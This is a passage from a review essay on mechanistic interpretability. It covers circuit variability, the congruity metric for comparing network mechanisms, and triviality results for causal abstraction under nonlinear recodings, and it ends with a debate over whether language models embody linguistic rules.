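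The team then looked for connections shared across the five conditions. Those that appeared in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model with more than 70 million weights. Those that appeared in all five kept 71% of the accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Redundancy would explain this drop, because if information can travel by either of two routes, each extraction may keep only one, and then neither route appears in every circuit. The 85-point gap described earlier, between tests with and without the extra outgoing connections, comes from the connections common to all five conditions in Pythia-1.4b.

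Interchange interventions supported the same conclusion. The researchers replaced the whole residual stream at the last word with its value on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output then matched the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This evidence is limited because the swaps worked best in late layers, where the model may already have found the answer. They could therefore show that the model stores its answer in the same form for rare and common words without showing that it finds the answer in the same way.

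Because the study found no difference, the team also had to show that their usual procedure could detect one. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determined whether the network should copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of them, removing the later attention heads damaged only the copying and removing the later MLPs damaged only the memorised answers, so these networks used different parts for the two rules. The usual procedure detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and circuits for different rules by 21%. A circuit scored 99.9% on its own rule and 58% on the other, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%.

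The control shows that the procedure can detect two clearly separate mechanisms, but it is less certain whether it would detect two partly overlapping ones in a pretrained model. The researchers also note that they defined circuits by connections between whole components, so the models could still use different features within a component for different words. They did find one difference inside the models, which reached their answer in later layers when the words were rare.

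A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. The circuits differed but worked across bands. They had a small advantage on their own band, but it was statistically reliable in only one of the five models. Rare words did not consistently need larger circuits in this task.

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of the variation. The extraction method may be unstable, several small circuits may each be sufficient, or the model may contain several independent pathways. Their results directly support the first two. The third also fits the results, but testing it would require disabling several circuits together. They recommend extracting at least three circuits and keeping the connections that appear in most of them. They also advise against claiming that two circuits are different mechanisms before testing each on the other's inputs.

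### Comparing explanations without writing them down

If one algorithm can have many circuits, comparing single circuits is a poor way to tell whether two networks use the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose comparing families of networks instead. An implementation of an interpretation is any network that the interpretation correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

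Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. To compare networks 1 and 2, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Make a variant of each network by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour. The variant should still have the same interpretation as the original.
2. Record the activations of the networks and their variants on the same inputs. Measure the distance between two networks by how badly a linear map converts the activations of one into those of the other, in both directions.
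3. Check whether network 1 is at least as close to its own variant as it is to network 2. Score 1 if it is and 0 if not. Do the same for network 2.
4. Repeat this n times with new variants and add up the scores to get s.

The final result, called congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Suppose n is 10, which makes 20 comparisons. If the two networks have different interpretations, each should always be closer to its own variant, so s is 20 and congruity is 0. If they share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant only by chance, about half the time, so s is about 10 and congruity is about 1.

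The formula can give a congruity of 1 even when the algorithms are different. Suppose network 1's variants are all very similar to it, while network 2's variants differ widely from it. Network 1 could then win all of its comparisons and network 2 could lose all of its own, which also gives s = 10. The result therefore depends on the changes in step 1 producing a comparable range of variants for both networks.

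### Six ways to recognise a permutation

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers, each from 1 to 10, contains every number exactly once. The table shows the central idea of each program, with the shorter list "3 1 2" as an example.

| Program | Method | On "3 1 2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sort, then check that neighbours differ by the same amount | 1 2 3 gives differences 1, 1 |
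| 2 | sort in descending order, add each number's position (counting from 0), check that all results are equal | 3 2 1 becomes 3 3 3 |
| 3 | sort, combine with the reversed list, check that the sums are equal | 1+3, 2+2, 3+1 |
| 4 | sort, then check that odd and even numbers alternate | odd, even, odd |
| 5 | look for two equal numbers | none |
| 6 | replace each number by how many others are smaller, then look for repeats | 2 0 1, no repeats |

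The first four programs sort the list, and the last two look for duplicates. The researchers compiled each program into a transformer and then trained 100 more transformers to match its internal steps, varying the number of layers, heads and dimensions. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy could not be used to tell the programs apart.

Congruity was high between networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 within the group of four sorting programs, and 0.01 between that group and the other two. The intermediate value of 0.43 suggests that congruity can show when two algorithms share a major step but differ in the rest. However, the networks were favourable cases, because their training had forced them to follow the programs step by step.

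The next test used language models on the indirect object task. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit, and that Pythia models of different sizes share another. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by changing the outputs of heads outside its circuit, and compared activations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families.

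This agrees with the earlier studies, but models in one family also have the same training data and basic design, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. A more convincing test would include two models from one family that solve a task differently, or two from different families that solve it the same way. Some pairs also scored higher than expected, such as Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium, and the researchers don't know why.

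If the method proves reliable, it could save researchers a lot of work by letting them explain a small model and then check whether the explanation also fits a large one. But congruity can't supply the explanation, and it requires knowing which parts of each model are unimportant for the task.

Sun and Toneva prove that equivalence between networks is meaningful only at a chosen level of detail. Any two networks with the same outputs share the interpretation "compute the answer in one step". If we could choose a different level of detail for each comparison, every pair of networks that behave alike would count as equivalent, and we would learn only about their behaviour.

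### Which differences matter?

Some of these differences are harmless. Two descriptions can use different words for the same variables, as the two XOR formulas do. One can also leave out steps that the other includes, as the abstract account of modular addition leaves out the steps that distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm. Differences between circuits are also harmless when they arise only because an extraction method chose between equally good connections, as long as nobody mistakes one of these circuits for the complete mechanism.

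Descriptions are rivals when they predict different results for the same input or intervention. The readings "not both" and "neither" are rivals. So are "it recognises the digit's shape" and "it recognises the ink's colour", which give the same predictions for ordinary images but different ones for a digit in the wrong colour. Choosing the wrong description leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and people often want an explanation so that they can make such predictions.

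Descriptions that locate the same value in different parts of a network may be compatible or may conflict. If two neurons hold copies of a value, a description that names either one as storing it is true. But someone who switches off one neuron and expects the value to disappear will be wrong, as Wang and colleagues were when they removed the name mover heads from GPT-2 small and other heads took over.

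Some philosophers of science, known as explanatory pluralists, would call the search for a single explanation a mistake. They think the world is too complex for one complete account, and that different explanations can be true together because they answer different questions or simplify in different ways. Networks can have more than one true description. For example, Sun and Toneva's proof includes a network that runs two circuits side by side and averages their outputs. Both circuits are real parts of the network, so neither is the only correct one.

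Méloux and colleagues accept that explanations with different purposes can coexist, and they tried to exclude such cases by fixing the behaviour to be explained and the kind of simplification allowed. They also consider the more pragmatic reply that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the network, whether or not it is unique. They compare this to classical mechanics, where physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions, which describe a moving object in terms of different basic quantities but make identical predictions.

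Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend parts of both positions. They argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts people already have and on what they want to do. Someone who needs a safety guarantee needs a more precise explanation than someone who wants to steer a model in a rough direction. Yet they hold that each network has a single underlying explanation in its learned structure, which human explanations can match more or less closely. They call an explanation faithful only if it matches the network's intermediate steps at each layer as well as its outputs.

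Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument that philosophers use to defend the truth of scientific theories. They argue that it would be a miracle for networks to predict new data accurately if their internal representations corresponded to nothing in the world. This gives some reason to think that networks contain real structure for an explanation to describe, but it doesn't by itself show that only one description of that structure is correct.

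The two positions can be combined. A network has one set of weights, and every intervention on it has a definite result. Many descriptions can be true of those results, in different terms and at different levels of detail, but two that predict opposite results for the same intervention can't both be right. The comparison with mechanics is limited because physicists can prove that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions are equivalent for the systems they both cover. Most competing explanations of a network have only passed the same limited set of tests, and a further experiment may still distinguish between them.

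## With a flexible enough mapping, does every network implement every algorithm?

The competing descriptions of the small XOR networks all had to use a restricted mapping, in which each variable of a formula corresponded to particular neurons. If researchers may use any mapping, far more descriptions could fit the same network. Philosophers noticed this problem in theories of computation decades before anyone tested it on neural networks.

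### A rock that runs a program

Suppose a system runs a program whenever its states map onto the program's states and change in step with them. A rock warming in the sun passes through four different states, r1 to r4. A program for a blinking light goes "on, off, on, off". If we count r1 and r3 as "on" and r2 and r4 as "off", the rock has run the program. We can do the same for any other four-step program, because nothing limits how we pair the states. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) used arguments of this kind to show that this theory of computation makes it trivial. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention an earlier version by Ian Hinckfuss.

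The pairing covers only what the rock actually did. A program also determines what would have happened if the light had been off in the first second, which the pairing does not specify. This is why Chalmers also required the causal relations between the parts to match.

Interchange interventions test for such relations. But researchers usually recode a network's activations first, for example by rotating them, and the recoding can bring the problem back.

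### Turning one algorithm into another

The altered equality algorithm of Geiger, Harding and Icard, in which D1 records whether the first pair is equal and D2 holds the final answer, shows what a recoding can do. This one turns it into the original algorithm, which compares B1 and B2:

B1 = D1

B2 = 1 if D1 = D2, otherwise 0

| First pair | Second pair | D1, D2 | B1, B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
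| equal | equal | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| equal | unequal | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| unequal | equal | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| unequal | unequal | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

Each combination of D values has its own combination of B values, so the recoding loses no information. If the input is an equal pair followed by an unequal one, setting B1 to 0 changes the B values from 1, 0 to 0, 0. These translate back to D values of 0, 1, and the output becomes 1. The original algorithm predicts the same output, because it now compares two unequal pairs.

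If we had set D1 to 0 directly, the output would not have changed, because nothing reads D1. The intervention on B1 worked only because translating back also rewrote D2, which holds the final answer. So the recoding did the comparison that the original algorithm does in its last step.

### A proof that any algorithm fits

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove how far this can go. For any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions, some reversible recoding of the network's layers makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network. The result covers the interventions that researchers normally perform, which copy values from runs on actual inputs. The conditions are:

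- It is possible to list the inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, for each possible answer, some activations would make the rest of the network give that answer.
- The network has a neuron for every variable of the algorithm, in the right order, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
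- The network solves the task.

None of these conditions concerns how the network solves the task. The proof builds a recoding that acts as an enormous lookup table. It assigns a label to every activation vector the network reaches and stores that label in every coordinate of the recoded layer.

Suppose a layer of the recoded equality network has three coordinates, one for B1, one for B2 and one spare. An input with two equal pairs might have the code (17, 17, 17), and an input with an unequal pair followed by an equal one the code (42, 42, 42). Swapping B1 from the second input into the first gives (42, 17, 17). No ordinary run produces this code, so the recoding can assign it to any unused activation vector. With B1 from input 42 and B2 from input 17, the algorithm outputs no, so the recoding picks an unused vector from which the rest of the network also outputs no.

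There are always enough unused vectors. If one vector leads to "no", so do the uncountably many vectors sufficiently close to it, while there are only countably many mixed codes. The spare coordinate preserves the labels for later layers, where the proof repeats the construction.

The recoding now contains the algorithm's answer to every possible swap. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer. Chalmers's causal requirement does not rule this out, because the swaps do change the output as the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the original ones. They also suggest reading the proof more positively, as a recipe for controlling a network in terms of any suitable algorithm.

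The conditions are idealised but fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, assuming unlimited numerical precision, transformers with random weights almost certainly give every input its own activations. Some language models can't make every token in their vocabulary the top prediction, but earlier research suggests that this seldom matters in practice.

### Untrained networks that pass the test

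A recoding that exists in theory might be impossible to find. Sutter and colleagues therefore searched for recodings with distributed alignment search (DAS), but replaced its usual rotation with a reversible neural network. Adding layers to this network or widening them allows a more complicated recoding.

The first experiment used the equality task and a trained three-layer network. When the mapping was a rotation, the two algorithms that compute equalities scored much lower at the third layer than at earlier ones, as in the original experiments. When the mapping was a ten-layer reversible network, both scored almost perfectly at all three layers. The rotation results seemed to show where the network stores the two equalities, but with the more flexible mapping every layer looks equally suitable.

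The researchers then repeated the search on networks with random weights, which can't do the task. The most complex recodings still reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80%.

The results for language models were more extreme. The task was to identify the indirect object, as in the earlier sentence about Mary and John. The algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then answers with the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights, intervening at the middle layer. They found a perfect alignment for the untrained version of every model. They could also align the algorithm, though less accurately, with the fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task.

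An untrained model fails the task and doesn't satisfy the theorem's last condition, but it can still score perfectly on IIA. This is because IIA mostly measures what happens after a swap, and the recoding determines which activations a swap produces. The recoding can map each swapped run to activations from which the model happens to give the required name. The failure would still show up in runs without a swap, so a high IIA means little unless the model's accuracy on those runs is also high.

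For one of five versions of the largest model trained from different random seeds, the search found only a poor alignment, even with a nonlinear recoding. That version had learned the task, and the researchers suspect that they hadn't tuned the search well enough.

### The algorithm that stayed near 50%

One algorithm for the equality task stores only the identity of the first object, and its IIA stayed at about 50% under every kind of recoding. This was the only algorithm for which reversible networks could not learn the recodings that the theorem guarantees, although Geiger, Harding and Icard report the failure without limiting it to this algorithm.

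Sutter and colleagues first checked whether the network had discarded the object's identity. They ran it on 1,280,000 random inputs and found no two with the same activations. Nine repetitions gave the same result, so the activations still seemed to contain the object's identity.

Next they measured how well the recoding fitted its own training examples. Its IIA on those examples was over 99% when there were 1,000 of them, but no higher than 55% when there were 1,280,000. The limit was probably the reversible network's capacity to memorise swaps.

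The problem was probably so hard because the trained network had pushed the activations of inputs it treats alike very close together, and the recoding would have had to separate them again. At the third layer, the closest inputs overall were only 0.0003 apart, while the closest inputs with different answers were about 0.09 apart. A score of 50% is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing, though it does suggest that the network has no easy way of using it.

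### Would it help to allow only linear maps?

The obvious way to rule out lookup tables is to allow only rotations and other linear maps. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode variables as directions or flat subspaces of their activations. Researchers have used linear maps to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and many other tasks. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model shown to represent a causal variable nonlinearly.

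That record is less impressive than it sounds, because researchers who search only with linear maps can find only linear representations. The hypothesis also allows representations that span several directions. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a linear map can isolate the plane that contains it. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers likewise lies in a flat subspace.

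There are clearer exceptions outside large language models. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a vector whose direction encoded the symbol and whose length encoded its position. The vectors for an "A" in the second position and an "A" in the fifth therefore lie along the same line, so any linear subspace that contains one also contains the other. In a transformer trained on the board game Othello, one team found a nonlinear representation of the board, but a later study reported a linear one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also cites a 2021 study by White and colleagues, in which a nonlinear version of Hewitt and Manning's structural probe recovered syntax better than the linear version.

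Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, help to explain why training often produces nearly linear representations. They consider images of squares and circles that are either red or blue. For the red images, they take the direction from the average circle to the average square, and they do the same for the blue images. If the network represents shape linearly, the two directions are parallel and their cosine similarity is 1. For a simplified network without nonlinear functions, they prove that training ends with

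cosine similarity = (1 − √(νᵢₙ νₒᵤₜ)) / (1 + √(νᵢₙ νₒᵤₜ))

Here ν measures how strongly the data separate red squares and blue circles from the remaining images, relative to how strongly they separate squares from circles. The first distinction depends on shape and colour together. The formula uses the value of ν for the inputs, νᵢₙ, and for the outputs that the network has to learn, νₒᵤₜ. If those outputs label shape and colour separately, νₒᵤₜ is 0 and the directions become parallel. With νᵢₙ = 1 and νₒᵤₜ = 1/4, the similarity is only 1/3.

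In an image network with nonlinear functions, the similarity rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. Yang and colleagues also proved that two common nonlinear functions make the directions less parallel, and found signs of this effect in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. We should therefore expect roughly linear representations when a task treats concepts separately, but training doesn't guarantee them. A linear map may miss part of a variable or, in unusual cases, all of it.

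Linear maps don't completely remove the triviality problem either. The original DAS experiments showed that rotations can raise the IIA of very wide random networks. Sutter and colleagues also found that a linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded the language model's accuracy, so the map may itself have learned part of the task.

### Can a swap create the effect it measures?

Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that swapping values in a linear subspace can produce an "interpretability illusion". The swap changes the output as predicted, but does so by activating a pathway that the network wasn't using for the variable in question. A network with three neurons shows how this can happen:

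h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 2·h2 + h3

The output always equals x, which reaches it through h3. h1 has no effect on the output, and h2 is 0 on every input. Suppose we swap only the component along the direction halfway between h1 and h2, using x = 0 as the base and x = 1 as the source. The source and base differ by (1, 0) in these two neurons, and the projection of this difference onto the halfway direction is (½, ½). The swap therefore changes the activations from (0, 0, 0) to (½, ½, 0), and the output becomes 2·½ + 0 = 1, as it would if this direction stored x.

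The neuron that normally carries x still has its base value of 0. The swap worked because h1, which differs between the two inputs but has no effect, pushed h2 to a value it never takes in an ordinary run. Swapping h1 alone or h2 alone would do nothing, and swapping h3 alone would change the answer. Checking each part separately is easy with three neurons, but in a large model nobody knows in advance how to divide the subspace.

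According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. The small network supports the second point. If we define implementation by abstraction after a rotation, the halfway direction stores x, because every swap along it has the predicted effect. In an ordinary run, though, x goes through h3. The halfway direction is therefore good enough for controlling the output, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know what the network normally does.

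### Charging for a complicated map

Another response is to allow nonlinear maps but to trust an alignment less if it needs a complicated one. Sutter and colleagues' results for the 410-million-weight Pythia model give some support for this. The model began to learn the indirect object task at around training step 3,000. A nonlinear map with eight layers gave a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, and even before it began. Nonlinear maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training progressed. Linear maps came close only at the end, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. The alignment therefore needed a simpler map as the model learned the task.

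The researchers say these curves incline them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but they can't justify this formally. To do so, they would have to decide how much accuracy an extra layer is worth, and whether to measure complexity by layers, width or something else. A strict penalty on complexity would also count against a network that actually uses a nonlinear representation.

Researchers had the same dispute over probes, because a probe too weak to learn a property by itself may also miss information that the network has. They proposed using control tasks, reporting accuracy and complexity together, measuring how much the probe compresses the labels, or finding directions without using labels. None of these settled the dispute, and choosing how flexible a map to allow is no easier with interventions, because an intervention shows that a change affects the output, but a flexible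 enough map can itself create that change.

### Does the map work on new inputs?

The lookup table in the proof works because it already contains every input, and it would fail on any input its builder had left out. Similarly, we chose the pairing between the rock and the blinking light after seeing what the rock did, so it doesn't predict the rock's next state. This suggests testing a map on inputs that weren't used to build it.

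Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on new sentences, and the untrained language models still scored 100%, but those sentences used the same names as the training sentences. When they tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find a working alignment for the untrained model with 410 million weights. The fully trained model still had a perfect alignment with a nonlinear map and a fairly high one with a linear map. I find this the most useful result in the paper, because it separates the model that can do the task from the one that can't, even when the map is allowed to be nonlinear. However, it comes from only one model size, one layer and one algorithm.

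A map also has to be tested on inputs that differ from the training inputs in ways the algorithm treats as irrelevant, such as new names or a new kind of object. In the equality task the objects are random vectors, so practically every test input is new. The untrained networks still scored over 80%, presumably because the test vectors came from the same distribution as the training vectors.

Geiger, Harding and Icard answer the triviality argument mainly by appealing to generalisation. They accept even strange recodings, because these still let us control the network in the algorithm's terms, but they ask when a claim of implementation explains something. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If we explain this by the equality algorithm, we should expect the child to succeed with shapes and arrows too. If the child fails, the internal state we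 called "sameness" represents at most sameness within a limited domain.

They cite 2025 experiments by Huang and colleagues (a different team from the one that built the decompiler) that tested this idea on language models. Huang's team used linear maps to find the variables of an algorithm, then used those variables to predict whether a model would answer new versions of a task correctly. For example, if a task asks whether a price lies between two numbers, the new version might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. The variables helped predict the model's behaviour in cases where other methods could fail.

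*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) builds a similar requirement into the definition of abstraction, though for causal models in general rather than neural networks. Under this definition, an abstraction has to hold across a range of conditions, and the method looks for the mapping with the smallest worst-case error over data distributions close to the observed one. Someone still has to choose the range, and a lookup table would pass if the range were too narrow.

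### Keeping the parts separate

A map could also be flexible in one respect and strict in another. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, start with activations already divided into blocks, each of which determines one variable of an algorithm. They conclude that a recoding leaves every such abstraction intact only if it doesn't mix the contents of different blocks. Within that limit, it may recode each block in any reversible way, however nonlinear, and may move coordinates to new places.

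They illustrate the rule with two blocks that hold one binary value each, x1 and x2. The recoding replaces x1 with y1, which is 1 when x1 and x2 differ and 0 when they are the same, and keeps x2 as y2. Setting x1 to 0 now means copying the current value of y2 into y1, which is no longer a simple intervention that fixes one variable at a chosen value. Reading x1 requires both y1 and y2.

The recoding between the two equality algorithms breaks the rule in the same way, because B2 depends on both D1 and D2. If D1 and D2 are separate blocks, the altered algorithm doesn't count as an implementation of the original. The lookup table breaks the rule in every coordinate, because each one contains a label for the whole layer.

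Some abstractions can survive a recoding that mixes blocks. For example, if a variable depends only on whether two values in its block differ, flipping both values whenever a value in another block is 1 leaves the variable unchanged. Zaghw and colleagues guarantee only that a recoding that mixes blocks will break at least one abstraction that someone could have built on the blocks.

Their theory also assumes that we already know the blocks. If each neuron were its own block, the rule would forbid the rotations needed for the trained equality network. Some methods can recover blocks from data under special assumptions, and the team tried one on artificial data with known causes. They trained eleven small networks, five of which reconstructed the data well enough to use. Interventions designed for one of the five also worked in the other four, with a normalised error of at most 0.012, compared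 with about 0.008 for reconstructing the data. Nobody has shown that the blocks in a language model can be recovered this way. If researchers choose the blocks by searching for the algorithm they want to find, the rule doesn't prevent the mapping, rather than the network, from computing the algorithm.

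## Are linguistic rules in the network, or only true of its behaviour?

Even researchers who agree on which mappings to allow can disagree about what it means for a language model to follow a linguistic rule. It may mean only that the rule predicts the model's output, or it may mean that part of the model applies the rule, for example by recording whether the subject is singular or plural and using that to choose the verb form.

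Even as descriptions of behaviour, linguistic rules are only roughly true of some models. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) shows results for GPT-2 on sentences such as "the keys to the cabinet are on the table". With plural subjects, GPT-2 always gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one. With singular subjects, it did so 79% of the time. People get about 85% of such verbs right. The article appeared with commentaries from linguists, philosophers and psychologists, who disagree about what can be inferred from such results about the inside of a model.

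### Rules as real patterns

Futrell and Mahowald think the subject rule is real even if no part of the network neatly corresponds to it. They borrow the idea of a "real pattern" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Data contain a pattern if a description shorter than the data lets us predict them. One of their examples, taken from Stephen Wolfram, is the fraction 3227/555, or 5.8144144144… The description "8, then 144 over and over" gives the millionth decimal, a 4, without long division. By contrast, a message is random if you have to send all of it to get it across, as the philosopher Ryan Nefdt explains in a blog post for Oxford University Press.

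A pattern can have exceptions. Suppose a network chooses between "is" and "are" in 1,000 sentences and picks each about half the time. Listing its choices takes 1,000 bits, one per sentence. If the subject rule predicts 950 of the choices, we can state the rule and then say which 50 sentences are exceptions. Identifying the exceptions takes about

1,000 × (−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95) ≈ 286 bits

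The rule therefore shortens the description a great deal, although it is wrong about one sentence in twenty.

Dennett imagines aliens who predict people's movements from physics, by tracking atoms, and have no concept of belief or desire. They could predict that a woman will walk to a café. But the explanation "she wants coffee and believes the café sells it" is far shorter, and it also lets us predict what she would do if she believed the café was closed. Futrell and Mahowald argue that anyone who explained subject-verb agreement by listing neurons, without the concept of a subject, would be in the aliens' position. They expect the underlying mechanism to be messy. For example, Papadimitriou and colleagues found in 2021 that BERT represents being a subject as a matter of degree, and that it represents the subject of "the dog chased the cat" as more clearly a subject than the subject of a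 passive sentence.

This is a weak sense of "real", because the subject rule would be an equally real pattern in two networks that gave identical answers by different methods. One network could look back from the verb to find the subject, while the other could carry the subject's grammatical number forward word by word.

### The Game of Life

Nefdt and James Ladyman object that this account gets real patterns backwards. In their reply to the commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald say that the objection draws on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider, a certain group of five live cells, reappears every four steps one cell further along a diagonal. So we can predict, without working out what each cell does, that a glider will move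 100 cells diagonally in 400 steps if nothing gets in its way.

In the Game of Life, simple rules produce complex patterns. Futrell and Mahowald describe the opposite, where a messy network underlies a tidy linguistic theory. They argue that beliefs are a better comparison. Most people believe that the moon isn't cheese without ever having thought about it, so probably nothing in the brain consistently corresponds to that belief, but the concept of belief still helps us predict what people will do.

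The reply is sound under that definition, because a real pattern only has to make prediction shorter, whatever mechanism produces it. But anyone can derive the glider's movement from the rules of the game, whereas nobody can derive a belief from a description of neurons. Agreement falls between these two examples, since researchers can already trace part of it to particular heads and neurons.

Nefdt and Ladyman also ask whether the patterns are in the language or in speakers' heads. If they are in the language, the subject rule may mainly describe the English text that GPT-2 learned to predict, rather than how GPT-2 predicts it.

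### Patterns or algorithms?

The philosopher Raphaël Millière accepts that linguistic structures are real patterns but thinks this description understates what researchers can find out. Many regularities count as real patterns. "GPT-2 does better with plural subjects" could be one, but unlike an algorithm it doesn't describe a procedure. Millière argues that language models implement specific algorithms and that researchers can use causal abstraction to test which ones.

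For subject-verb agreement, Millière suggests an algorithm with variables for the subject's number, the attractor's number and the verb's form. If a model implements the subject rule this way, swapping in a different value for the subject's number should change the verb, while doing the same for the attractor's number should not. He would accept only reasonably simple mappings between the algorithm and the model, and would also require the algorithm to predict the model's behaviour under new interventions and on unfamiliar inputs. If the model uses a different algorithm from the one linguists propose, he thinks that would also be informative, because it might lead them to reconsider how people produce agreement.

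Futrell and Mahowald share the aim but expect less tidy answers, because models and brains both spread their computations over many parts and often compute only approximately. A search for a circuit that implements a rule exactly would probably fail in either.

Another difficulty is that a grammar may not be an algorithm at all. Millière says that linguists have traditionally treated grammars as hypotheses about algorithms, since a grammar specifies how to build and transform structured representations. But the subject rule fits both procedures described above, looking back and carrying forward. A successful exchange just before the verb shows that the model uses the subject's number without showing how it identified the subject, which is the part a grammar is mainly about.

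### Can a network learn a formal theory?

The linguist Thomas McCoy argues that neural networks can embody formal theories. He and his colleagues tested this with Optimality Theory, which explains sound patterns through ranked rules that may conflict, such as "begin every syllable with a consonant" and "don't add sounds". They trained a network on many artificial languages that the theory allows, to make it better at learning new ones. It could then learn a new language's syllable patterns from 100 examples, compared with 20,000 for a standard network, and could handle longer words than any it had seen.

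The network could also learn languages that are impossible under the theory, but it needed far more examples. McCoy suggests that such a network may be gradient at Marr's algorithmic level while the discrete theory describes it at the computational level.

The experiment shows that a network can acquire the preferences a formal theory describes. McCoy considers it an open question whether ordinary language models have done so, and mentions computer code in the training data as one possible source of such preferences. Futrell and Mahowald say it would be a "striking victory" for generative grammar, the formal tradition Noam Chomsky founded, if its machinery were found in a model with few built-in assumptions. Until then, they give more credit to the rival view that people learn language from patterns of use, because language models were designed in that spirit and succeeded.

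Learning speed is still a fact about behaviour, so a more direct test would be to look for the ranked rules inside the syllable network, reverse the order of two of them, and check whether the network's preferences change as the theory predicts.

### The same answers from different steps

Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, doubts that language models are good models of how people process language. His main argument applies to any inference from behaviour to an algorithm, because different algorithms can produce the same behaviour. For example, in the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. One program can work upwards from the start, while another works out the previous two numbers from scratch every time it needs them. Both give 832,040 as the 30th number, but the first needs 28 additions and the second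 832,039.

Resnik finds the same thing in biology, where sharks detect prey by electric fields and dolphins by echoes. He also imagines two aliens who read nearly everything ever written and become excellent conversationalists within a year. He sees no reason to expect their brains to work like ours, and uses the name "argument from amazingness" for the inference that they do.

Futrell and Mahowald do expect some similarity between language models and people. They rely on a principle from Cao and Yamins that a problem with many competing constraints has few solutions, so different systems tend to arrive at similar ones. Sorting a list is easy and has dozens of algorithms, but vision and language are hard and should have fewer solutions. Resnik answers that language is hard partly because it consists of very different subproblems, which a system could solve separately. Futrell and Mahowald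 think the evidence favours much more unified processing, and add that dolphin scientists would learn a lot from studying sharks. That is a good reason to study language models, but researchers would still have to examine the models' internal workings to discover how they process language.

Nair and Phillips (2026) raise a similar problem about reading. Psycholinguists often use language models to calculate a word's surprisal:

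surprisal = −log₂ (probability of the word given the words before it)

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. In many languages, words with higher surprisal generally take longer to read. But surprisal doesn't adequately explain how much people slow down over certain sentence structures, or how they respond when a sentence reverses who did what to whom. Nair and Phillips therefore want theories of the mental steps from one word to the next. Timing can help identify those steps, just as it would distinguish the two Fibonacci programs.

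### Symbols as a description of the problem

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, place symbols and networks at different levels of analysis. In their view, a grammar or logic describes the problem a mind or network has to solve (Marr's computational level), and the network approximates the solution by other means.

The traditional evidence that people think in symbols is that they combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce sentences nobody has said before, and learn from few examples. Neural networks now do similar things. For instance, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that matched no sentence in its training data. Griffiths and colleagues therefore conclude that such abilities no longer show that people use symbolic algorithms. Symbols still help explain the networks' behaviour, because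 the networks learned from language, computer code and mathematics, all of which have symbolic structure.

The argument works only if the networks don't run symbolic algorithms. If they do, their success is not evidence that a system can succeed without such algorithms. Griffiths and colleagues recognise this and call for research on the networks' mechanisms. They think the networks might simply implement traditional symbolic systems or might work in an entirely different way, but they expect the truth to be in between.

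### Dials and switches

Boleda (2025) argues in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language* that models combine symbolic and continuous processing. A single neuron with a sigmoid activation function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), shows how this is possible. When x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0.50 to 0.73, so the output changes gradually with the input. When x rises from 5 to 6, the output rises only from 0.993 to 0.998. The neuron behaves more like a switch for large positive or negative inputs because its output stays close to 1 or 0.

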